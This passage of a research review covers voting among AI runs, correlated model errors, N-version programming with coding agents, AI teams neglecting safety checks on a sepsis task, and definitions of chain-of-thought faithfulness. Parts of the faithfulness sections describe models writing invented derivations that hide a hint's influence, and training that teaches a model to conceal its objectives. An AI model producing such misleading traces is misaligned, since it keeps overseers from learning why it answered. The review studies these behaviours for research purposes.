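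In their example, a run with a normal budget is wrong 16% of the time, and unlimited thinking would reduce this to 8%. In the shared-outcome model, repeated runs can reduce the error rate to *r* × 16% at best, where *r* is the correlation between runs, so enough repetition is more accurate than unlimited thinking if *r* is below about 0.5. They prove the result within their model but don't test it on real AI systems.

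Experimental results are mixed. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared independent runs with a sequence in which the model sees its previous answer and tries again. On competition mathematics and programming problems, independent runs did better for the same number of solutions. Voting over the answers in the sequence did not close the gap. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code did not lower accuracy, so longer input was not the main cause of the gap.

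This seems to be mainly because the model explored less after seeing an answer. Later attempts often repeated the earlier solution with little new thinking, so the two methods did not use equal numbers of tokens. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) made a model use the same number of tokens for refinement and voting, and found the opposite result. On GPQA-Diamond, with budgets of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, repeated refinement beat voting by 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points. Refinement may therefore work better when the model has to use its full token budget.

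Repeating the work can also take less compute than running every attempt to the end. According to *Parallel-Probe* (2026), the eventual majority answer first emerges, on average, at 31% of the length of the longest run. A system that monitors the runs could stop the slow ones early, though it might stop them before the majority has settled.

### When runs disagree

When runs disagree, a system can return the majority answer, add more runs, or return nothing and pass the case to a person. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) analyses votes that can end without a consensus. The table compares a simple majority with a rule that at least four of five runs must agree. It assumes that each question has two possible answers and that runs are wrong 20% of the time.

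| Rule | Errors | Pass rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five | Independent | 100% | 94.2% |
| Majority of five | Shared outcome on 30% of tasks | 100% | 89.9% |
| At least four agree | Independent | 74% | 99.1% |
| At least four agree | Shared outcome on 30% of tasks | 82% | 92.1% |

The stricter rule removes most errors if they are independent, but few of the shared ones, because runs that fail together also agree.

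A model can also examine the disagreement. In *HeavySkill* (2026), a model reads all the traces and works out a new answer, which helps most when fewer than half the runs are right. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a narrower task. Its system merges similar steps from three agents' traces into a tree. Wherever the traces diverge, an auditor model reads the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch, then picks a branch.

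In one example, the task is to work out how many pizzas to buy for six friends. One trace adds cheese and pepperoni slices together, although the two kinds of pizza have different numbers of slices. Another counts the buyer as a seventh eater. Each error is easy to spot at the step where the traces diverge.

The first three rows of the table use agents that had debated the question before the final choice.

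| Measure | Majority vote | Judge reading full traces | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks | 56.3% | 55.9% | 59.9% |
| School mathematics | 83.5% | 83.2% | 87.4% |
| Competition mathematics (AMC) | 19.3% | 18.1% | 24.7% |
| MuSiQue, questions that combine several facts | 29.8% | 30.5% | 34.2% |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 59.9% | 58.5% | 63.4% |
| Tokens used to choose an answer | None | 1,762 | 973 |

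The advantage is clearest when the majority is wrong but at least one agent is right. A majority vote always gets these cases wrong. On school mathematics, the auditor chose the right answer in 65.4% of them and the judge in 6.7%. When the majority was right, the auditor kept the right answer 97.3% of the time.

Part of the gain comes from training the auditor on questions from the same benchmarks. Without that training, the auditor beat voting by 2.5 points on MuSiQue and 1.1 on TriviaQA. The agents were also small models, and with the strongest one, the gain on school mathematics was under one point.

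No method of choosing among candidate answers can help when all of them are wrong, as they were for 83% of the majority vote's errors on MuSiQue and 76% on TriviaQA. The published percentages imply that the auditor corrected about 190 wrong majorities on MuSiQue but overturned about 80 right ones.

### Whether voting makes reasoning more faithful

In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) tested four models on 100 school mathematics problems, using one, five and twenty runs. For each run, the model also answered the question without writing any reasoning. Mehta counted the run as faithful if this answer differed from the run's original answer, because the reasoning had apparently changed the result.

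| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 runs | Faithfulness score with 1, 5 and 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 90%, 86% | 0.54, 0.51, 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 0.27, 0.89, 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98%, 99%, 98% | 0.44, 0.48, 0.54 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 81%, 86%, 83% | 0.26, 0.21, 0.22 |

Mehta concludes that the effect depends on the model, and suggests that Claude overthinks when it has to produce several traces. But the design can't show this, because the model produces every run in the same way, without seeing the others, and each run gets its own score. Voting happens afterwards and cannot change the scores, so their average should stay about the same however many runs there are.

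A jump from 0.27 to 0.89 suggests a fault in the data or the measurement. An accuracy of 74.3% is also impossible for 100 problems, so some results are probably missing. It is still unclear whether voting improves faithfulness.

Voting also creates a faithfulness problem. If three of five runs answer 30 and the user sees the trace from one of those three, that trace can at best describe how that run reached 30. It leaves out that the system chose 30 by a vote and that two runs gave other answers.

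### Agents that review each other

A reviewer built on another model may notice different mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and text that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. One review by the same model plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the same model. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the gain may come from having a better reviewer rather than a different one. The comparison is also less certain because Song had no raw output for the same-model reviews.

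In a team, agents may also leave the checking to one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Anthropic model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

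The teams' programs missed more cases than the single agents' programs did. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models. It was about 35 points lower with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points lower or less with the other two models.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried having programmers review each other's work, giving each programmer a separate reviewer, and having the manager review everything. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to test the safety of the whole system.

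Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they found fewer of its failures. They were also less likely to fix the failures they did find. Across all five models, the share of cases caught was 24 points higher for single agents than for teams. After adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points.

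This doesn't prove that less checking caused the gap, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them. The model that labelled the behaviours also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, the same adjustment reduced the difference only from 12 to 10 points.

The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. Compared with ordinary teams, this raised the safety score by 32 points on the sepsis task and 8.5 on the news task. Appointing this programmer without the written requirements raised it by 26 points on the sepsis task but only 1.5 on the news task.

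## Measuring whether the copies fail independently

A vote among copies is less reliable the more often the copies make the same mistake. Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed, because some aircraft and railway systems run two or more separately written programs and compare their outputs. This method, called N-version programming, relies on the assumption that the programs fail independently.

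### The Knight–Leveson experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

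Six of the versions never failed, and the average version failed on about 0.07% of inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They actually did so on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight versions failed at once.

Shared teaching doesn't explain this, because the common faults turned up at both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, covered only one of the two possible cases (an angle of 0 or 180 degrees). Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works.

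### Why separate programmers make the same mistakes

A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had explained how programmers who never meet can produce correlated failures. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on a given input. Two programmers picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

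chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Independence would give only the first term. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard.

For example, suppose 2% of inputs are hard, half of all programmers get any given hard input wrong, and nobody gets the other inputs wrong. Each program then fails on 1% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.01% of inputs. Instead, both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 0.5% of all inputs, which is 50 times as often.

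The effect is large even when no input is very hard. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's calculations, almost 99% of inputs cause no failures, no input causes more than a tenth of programs to fail, and the average program fails on 0.02% of inputs. A vote among five programs then cuts failures about a hundredfold, but would cut them more than 100,000-fold if the programs failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs, instead of the five needed if failures were independent.

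The formula describes programs picked at random. A particular pair may never fail on the same input, which is better than independence predicts, so a developer who can measure many candidates may find a good combination.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the 1986 specification to coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used 23 models, run through five coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex, and asked each model for one program in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. Twelve others never delivered the required program, five programs crashed and four gave wrong output. The agents had no chance to fix a rejected program, as Shape of Code points out.

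The 48 programs then ran on one million random inputs, and 27 programs never failed. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115.36 expected if they failed independently. The ratio for the students' programs was about ten, so the agents' programs may look more independent.

The programs probably don't fail independently. Each input with coincident failures counts once, whether two programs fail on it or 18 do, and the published figures are consistent with 18 programs all failing on the same 419 inputs and two others both failing on the remaining 10. One very poor program, with 10,469 failures, also inflates the expected number of coincidences. Without it, independence would predict only about 31, while the observed number would still be 429.

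### What voting gained

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 groups of three programs and took a majority vote in each. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group of three, and 11,844 groups (68%) never failed. They call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

However, if two programs in a triple are flawless, the majority vote is correct even when the third program fails. The table, calculated from the published counts, separates these triples from the rest.

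| Programs in the triple | Triples | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|---|
| At least two flawless programs | 10,296 | 0 |
| At most one flawless program, and no two that fail together | 1,548 | 0 |
| The two programs that share 10 failures | 46 | 10 |
| At least two of the 18 that share 419 failures | 5,406 | 419 |

Most of the perfect triples therefore resulted from the number of flawless programs in the pool. Only 1,548 were perfect because flawed programs made up for each other's errors, which is 22% of the 7,000 triples that had at most one flawless member. Even a single program picked at random had a 56% chance of being flawless.

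The fall in mean failures depends heavily on the program that failed 10,469 times, because two better programs can outvote it on nearly all of those inputs. Without that program, voting lowers the mean only from about 173 to 136. Voting protects well against one bad program, but a triple that contains two of the 18 still fails on all 419 inputs.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but their analysis of the faults only partly supports this. The main shared mistake is in the test of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is often larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, the points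 fit, but the faulty programs give the opposite result.

This is a mistake in geometry, and the specification is clear on this point. It is ambiguous about how to compare certain angles when rounding matters, which caused a smaller group of failures. Knight and Leveson also denied that their specification was to blame. Still, a sentence warning that the circle need not pass through all three points might have prevented most of the shared failures, and would have taken less work than writing extra versions.

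### Mixing models, languages and tools

Changing the language or the tool did little to make programs fail on different inputs. Among pairs of imperfect programs in different languages, 81 of 146 (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs. So did 87 of 158 pairs (55%) written with different tools and 34 of 52 pairs (65%) written with the same tool. These results come from one specification and one program per configuration.

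Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded solutions that failed three basic tests, as a developer would do before a vote. The remaining solutions passed every test 88% of the time on average. A vote of three raised this to 90% and a vote of five to 91%.

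To judge whether that is a good result, Nogueira and colleagues define redundancy effectiveness, the share of the possible gain that the vote achieves:

redundancy effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of its members)

A value of 1 means the vote did as well as independent versions would have done, and 0 means it gained nothing. The expected reliability comes from each version's failure rate. If three versions each fail one of ten tests, independent failures would give their vote a 75% chance of passing all ten. The actual vote passes all ten if the three failures fall on different tests, but fails if two fall on the same test. A single group can therefore score above 1, so the study adds up the gains over many groups before dividing.

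Overall effectiveness was 0.43 for three versions and 0.44 for five. The table shows how it depended on what the versions had in common.

| What the versions share | Three versions, shared | Three versions, mixed | Five versions, shared | Five versions, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt style | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

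Using different models matters most, while rewording the prompt has little effect. Which models are combined also makes a large difference. The best pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.59 with three versions and 0.69 with five, but one pair of weak models did worse with five versions than its members did on average.

Even so, no combination of models beat the best single model. The most reliable pair solved 97% of problems, while GPT-OSS alone solved 98%. A vote can achieve much of the possible improvement over its average member and still do worse than its best member.

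Different failures can also have the same cause. In one problem about finding which values on a grid were connected, 34 imperfect solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the solutions made the same mistake. They relied on totals such as the size of the grid and ignored how the values were arranged. Solutions that look diverse in a small test might well fail together on new inputs.

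### When models choose the same wrong answer

When programs fail on the same input, a vote can sometimes still succeed if their wrong outputs differ. Wrong answers are less likely to differ on multiple-choice questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions from HELM, a benchmark run by Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

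Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often in their errors. So did more accurate models, even after controlling for company and architecture. On HELM, agreement was about 5.5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy, compared with 2.2 points higher for models from the same company. Developers who pick the strongest model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than they expect.

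The 33% baseline assumes all wrong options are equally tempting. If one option attracts 70% of wrong answers and the other two attract 15% each, two unrelated models would agree 53.5% of the time when both are wrong. Some of the agreement Kim and colleagues found must come from tempting options, the same effect Eckhardt and Lee described. The cause makes no difference to a vote, since the wrong answer wins either way.

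In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Panels of model judges have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. By the effective-votes formula, the panel was worth 2.18 independent judges. A panel of 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* (2026) was worth about 2.6. Its error correlations averaged 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new model family helped more than adding a new prompt. Unlike the vote on Colombian law, this panel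 outperformed each of its members. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

Kim and colleagues also show that grading one model against another model's answers biases the scores. The grader marks a wrong answer as right whenever it makes the same mistake, so it overrates models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrates stronger models because it marks their correct answers as wrong on questions it got wrong itself.

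Models from different companies can also make the same confident errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 hard science questions from GPQA. The expected rates below come from a baseline that keeps each model's preference for certain answer letters.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Rate | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
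| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

The first two differences are unlikely to be chance, but the third could be (p = 0.07). GPT-4.1 and Claude made the shared errors consistently, giving the same answer in about 85% and 78% of repeated runs, respectively. The samples are very small, though, and some of the "errors" may be faults in the answer key. All four models got the same six questions wrong, including one where the key gave B and every model answered D.

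Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more alike in their errors, whereas in Nogueira and colleagues' programming tests the stronger models had more distinct failures. Faulty answer keys may help explain this conflict. As a model improves, questions with faulty keys make up a larger share of those it is marked wrong on, and good models would agree on these questions because they are right. The studies also differ in what they measured: Kim and colleagues checked whether two wrong answers match, and Nogueira and colleagues checked whether two programs fail the same tests more often than their failure rates predict. Both studies used models that newer ones have since overtaken, so we can't assume either pattern holds for current models.

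### Correlation created by the test

The way a developer runs a test can also make errors look related. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together. Such a group might suggest that the models lack the same piece of knowledge. But a single model's knowledge doesn't change between runs, so it can't cause the model to get two questions both right in some runs and both wrong in others.

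Ali found no such groups when every answer had its own random seed (the number that starts the random choices in a model's output). They appeared when all the questions in a run used the same seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. With a shared seed, a random draw that makes the answer B more likely can do so on every question at once.

Apart from overall ability, the strongest pattern in 24 models' answers to 500 questions was a preference for certain letters. It depended largely on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time. When Ali moved the options to new letters, the pattern followed the letters, not the questions. Counting a question as right only if the model got it right in all four arrangements removed most of the effect. The remaining effect was barely significant and came mainly from two pairs of near-identical models and Llama-3.2-1B.

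This doesn't refute the evidence that models choose the same wrong answers. Ali studied whether failures on groups of questions occur together, while Kim and colleagues studied answers to one question at a time. Ding's baseline also allows for letter preferences. But answer letters can still affect a measurement. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer kept the same content on only 35% of them.

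### Predicting which models will fail together

Knowing in advance which models make different mistakes would save developers a lot of testing. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict this from ordinary writing. They had 38 models answer 100 open-ended prompts 50 times each, then used compression to measure how much two models' texts had in common. If two texts share many patterns, a file containing both compresses to little more than the compressed size of one. Some of this similarity comes only from how often each character appears, so they repeated the measurement on scrambled text and used only the similarity that the scrambled version could not explain.

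They then compared this distance with the models' shared wrong answers on ten benchmarks. Unlike the 33% baseline, their measure of shared errors accounts for how tempting each question's wrong answers are. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the 20% of pairs with the most similar writing scored 0.167 and the 20% with the least similar writing scored 0.086, so even quite different models shared more errors than chance predicts.

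Differences in meaning were not a useful predictor. When Tieman and Markou grouped the pairs by how similar their answers were in meaning, the corresponding scores were 0.141 and 0.139.

The relationship between distance and shared errors is consistent but weak. After allowing for ability and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation averaged −0.216 and was negative on all ten benchmarks. This accounts for about 5% of the variation in rank. Distance could help narrow a long list of candidates, but Tieman and Markou have not tested whether picking distant models makes a vote more accurate.

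### Measuring independence on a real task

A developer who wants to know whether several agents fail independently has to test them on the task itself. The studies above suggest the following procedure:

1. **Collect cases with known answers.** They should resemble the real work, including its difficult cases, and should not be cases that the developer used to tune the agents.
2. **Keep the runs separate.** Give every answer its own seed. If the task has answer options, rotate them. Include a second run of one of the agents, to see how much a different model adds over simple repetition.
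3. **Record each result.** Store whether each agent was right on each case, and what it answered when it was wrong.
4. **Compare pairs.** Count the cases on which both agents were wrong. Under independence, the expected number is the product of their error counts divided by the number of cases.
5. **Test the vote.** Calculate its redundancy effectiveness, and compare its accuracy with that of the best single agent.
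6. **Read the shared errors.** Correct any faulty answer keys first. Then look for an unclear instruction or a common misconception that a better prompt could fix.

Suppose three agents decide whether to approve refunds, and the developer has 1,000 past requests for which the right decision is known. Agent A is wrong on 60, B on 100 and C on 140. All three are wrong on the same 20 requests.

| Pair | Both wrong | Expected if independent | Error correlation |
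|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30 | 6 | 0.34 |
| A and C | 35 | 8.4 | 0.32 |
| B and C | 40 | 14 | 0.25 |

The majority is wrong when at least two agents are. Adding the three pairs counts each case on which all three failed three times instead of once, so the number of wrong votes is:

30 + 35 + 40 − 2 × 20 = 65

With independent errors it would be about 27. The agents are right 90% of the time on average, the vote is right 93.5% of the time, and an independent vote would be right 97.3% of the time. Because each case here has a single answer, the developer can use these accuracies as the reliabilities in the formula:

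(93.5 − 90) / (97.3 − 90) = 0.48

The vote achieves about half of the possible gain, slightly better than the average for generated code. But agent A alone is right 94% of the time. A and the vote reach different decisions on only 35 requests. A is right on 20 of these and the vote on 15, a difference that chance could explain. There is no sign that using three agents improves the decisions.

The second agent may be more useful as a check. If the system accepts a decision only when A and B agree, and sends the other 100 requests to a person, it accepts 900 decisions, of which 30 are wrong, so its precision is 96.7%. Someone who assumed independence would have expected only six wrong decisions.

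Nogueira and colleagues measure how many standard deviations the number of shared failures is above the expected number. This score grows with the number of tests even if the correlation stays the same. It averaged 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, which they interpret as stronger correlation on difficult inputs. But each problem had about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests, and that alone would have raised the score to about 3.0. The error correlation is better for comparing test sets of different sizes.

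Testing for independence takes far more cases when errors are rare. If two agents are each wrong on 1% of cases, independence predicts one shared error in 10,000, so a test with 1,000 cases would usually contain none. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 inputs and their failures are independent, they would fail together once in 100 million. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 300 million tests with no shared failures.

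## Defining faithfulness so that it can be computed

Unlike errors and shared failures, faithfulness has no answer key, so researchers have to define it as something they can calculate before they can measure it.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separated two properties that researchers often confused. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. If a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, the judge may rely on the prediction for reasons that played no part in producing it.

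Two rules for testing follow from this distinction. First, people should not grade faithfulness by reading explanations, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. This seems to apply equally to a model judge that is given only the text. Second, a test should not compare the explanation with the right answer, because an explanation of a wrong prediction can be faithful.

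An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the sensible-looking highlights, but they would learn nothing about how the model works.

Most of the tests that Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed rest on one of three assumptions:

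- two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way;
- a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar;
- some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

None of these assumptions is safe. For example, two programs can sort every list correctly by different methods. Jacovi and Goldberg also expected any explanation to be unfaithful in some cases, because it simplifies the process it describes. They therefore asked for a graded definition, which would let people decide whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular model, task or kind of input.

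### Four conditions for a faithful trace

Barez and colleagues set a demanding standard. They call a trace faithful if it describes a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation, meaning a simplified account that includes the causes that matter and relates them correctly. They break this down into four conditions:

- **Causal relevance.** Each step matters to the conclusion. If someone can replace a step with its negation and the model still gives the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
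- **Causal dependence.** The conclusion depends on the reasoning. Suppose the triangle problem includes the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model answers 32 without mentioning that line. The steps it wrote are not the real reason for the answer.
- **Completeness.** The trace discloses every critical cause, though not every internal operation.
- **Soundness.** The reasoning meets the standards of its field, such as logic or law.

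Soundness does not fit well with the other three conditions. Barez and colleagues say it is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly, but then describe all four conditions as jointly necessary. The triangle trace that used 16 and answered 33 was faithful but not sound, so it makes more sense to treat soundness as validity and define faithfulness by the other three.

Causal relevance is hard to establish because models often have several routes to the same answer. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, a model still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12". Researchers can't tell from this result whether the model never used the step, or used it when it was there and switched to another route when it was gone.

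People often rationalise their own decisions, so the standard may also seem too strict. Barez and colleagues reply that people in critical jobs can be questioned against documents and other evidence, whereas users often accept a trace without such checks. Training can also teach a model to hide its objectives, and researchers can inspect a model's activations in ways that would be unacceptable with a person's thoughts. These are good reasons to want faithful traces, but they do not provide a way to measure faithfulness.

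### What a causal abstraction would require

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) sets out and then criticises a formal definition of causal abstraction. The definition treats an algorithm as a set of variables, each calculated from earlier ones. A map links the network's internal states to the values of these variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the matching change in the network.

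The usual trace for the triangle, with legs *a* and *b*, gives this algorithm:

*s* = *a*² + *b*²

*h* = √*s*

perimeter = *a* + *b* + *h*

To test it, a researcher runs the network on legs of 5 and 12 but replaces the activations that supposedly hold *h* with those from a run on legs of 6 and 8, where *h* is 10. With the same swap, the algorithm gives 5 + 12 + 10 = 27. If the network also answers 27, that supports the trace. If it still answers 30, those activations did not supply the hypotenuse used in the answer. Researchers repeat such swaps on many inputs and report how often the network and the algorithm agree.

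Before anyone can calculate this for a trace, they have to settle several things:

- **The internal variables.** No part of the network is labelled *h*. The value could be spread over many layers and positions. Once the model has written "13", the number is also in the text, so changing only the activations leaves the model with two conflicting values.
- **The interventions.** The researcher could use only values from real triangles, or also impossible ones such as 16. A network might match the algorithm on the first kind and not on the second.
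- **The level of detail.** An algorithm with a single step from the legs to the perimeter matches any network that answers correctly, so it explains nothing. A very detailed one would include how the network squares 12. The model chooses the level of detail when it writes the trace, and its computation may not divide at the same points.

Someone also has to translate the prose into variables and formulas, with the same risk of mistranslation as in a logic check.

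Even then, the result depends on how flexible the map is. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm. They also demonstrate this with language models whose weights were still random. These models could not identify who receives something in a sentence, yet the swaps matched the algorithm for that task 100% of the time, because the map supplied the structure that the networks lacked.

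Researchers usually avoid this problem by allowing only linear maps. But there is growing evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, and a linear map would miss it. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complex the map should be. Without that choice, it is unclear what it would mean for a trace to be a correct abstraction.

Researchers can also test for shared concepts instead of a whole algorithm. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, test whether a trace engages the same internal concepts that support the model's answer when it writes no trace. They then remove the shared concepts and measure how much the probability of the answer drops. How much the concepts overlapped did not reliably predict the size of the drop. The drop also varied between layers and was largest in the middle to late ones. Using the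 answer without a trace as the reference is questionable on hard problems, where the model may need the trace to find the answer.

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares how meaning develops across multiple layers of the model with how the written reasoning progresses. The hypothesis is that faithful and unfaithful traces follow different paths.

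### Three conditions on information

Another approach is to ignore the internal variables and examine how information gets from the prompt to the answer. *CASE* (2026) defines a trace as faithful if the prompt produces the trace and the trace alone produces the answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, turn the same idea into three conditions.

P is the prompt, C is the chain of thought and A is the answer. The conditions use entropy, H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a known result has zero.

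- **Sufficiency:** H(A | C) is low. Someone who knows the trace has little doubt about the answer.
- **Completeness:** I(P; A | C) is close to zero. This is the information that the prompt adds about the answer for someone who already knows the trace.
- **Necessity:** A depends causally on C. Changing the trace changes the answer.

The first two are linked by an identity:

I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C)

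This identity shows that a perfectly sufficient trace is always complete, because if the trace leaves no doubt about the answer, the prompt can't provide any more information about it. The three conditions are therefore not logically independent, although Jia and colleagues describe them that way. A complete trace can still be insufficient, for example when a model writes a vague trace and then picks an answer at random.

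The division into prompt, trace and answer is also unclear for an agent. A search result arrives in the middle of the run, but the agent did not write it. If the result counts as part of the trace, an answer copied from it passes through the trace, even if the agent's own reasoning was about something else.

### A hint decided by a coin

An example shows what the conditions can detect. Suppose a trigonometry problem ends by multiplying a cosine by 5. The prompt also includes a hint, and a fair coin toss decides whether it gives the answer as 4 or as 3. The model always gives the hinted answer. The table shows four ways it could do this.

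| What the model does | Doubt left by the trace | Added by the prompt | Does changing the trace change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the same general remarks either way, then copies the hint | 1 bit | 1 bit | No |
| Invents a derivation of the hinted answer, but copies the answer from the hint | 0 | 0 | No |
| Invents a derivation of the hinted answer, then follows the derivation | 0 | 0 | Yes |
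| Writes that it is using the hint, then follows what it wrote | 0 | 0 | Yes |

In the first row, the trace is the same for both hints, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the answer will be 3 or 4 and has one bit of uncertainty. Knowing the prompt removes all of that uncertainty, so completeness fails by 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

In the third row, if the hint is 4, the model writes that the cosine is 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4. If the hint is 3, it writes 0.6 and gets 3. The trace determines the answer, so the prompt adds no further information. If a researcher changes 0.8 to 0.6 and leaves the hint at 4, the model answers 3, so the trace is also necessary. The trace passes all three conditions without mentioning the hint, and gets the same results as the honest trace in the last row.

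Models do invent derivations like this. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues in which the hint was 4 and the model wrote a derivation containing the value 0.8. An analysis of the model's internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to find a value that would give 4.

Whether this is a fault in the definition depends on what the trace is supposed to explain. The conditions mainly concern how the trace leads to the answer, and they do not test how the model produced the trace. The model did multiply 0.8 by 5, so the trace correctly shows which number led to the answer. But it misleads a reader who wants to know whether the answer would be the same without the hint.

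Jia and colleagues seem to want to protect the second reader too, since their main example of incompleteness is a hint whose influence does not appear in the trace. But their formula is weaker, because it counts information as present if someone who knew the whole setup could recover it. Such a person could work out from 0.8 that the hint was 4, while an ordinary reader with a single trace could not. Barez and colleagues' definition of completeness requires the model to disclose the hint, so this trace would fail, but they give no formula for disclosure. The gap is serious for anyone who reads traces to find hidden influences.

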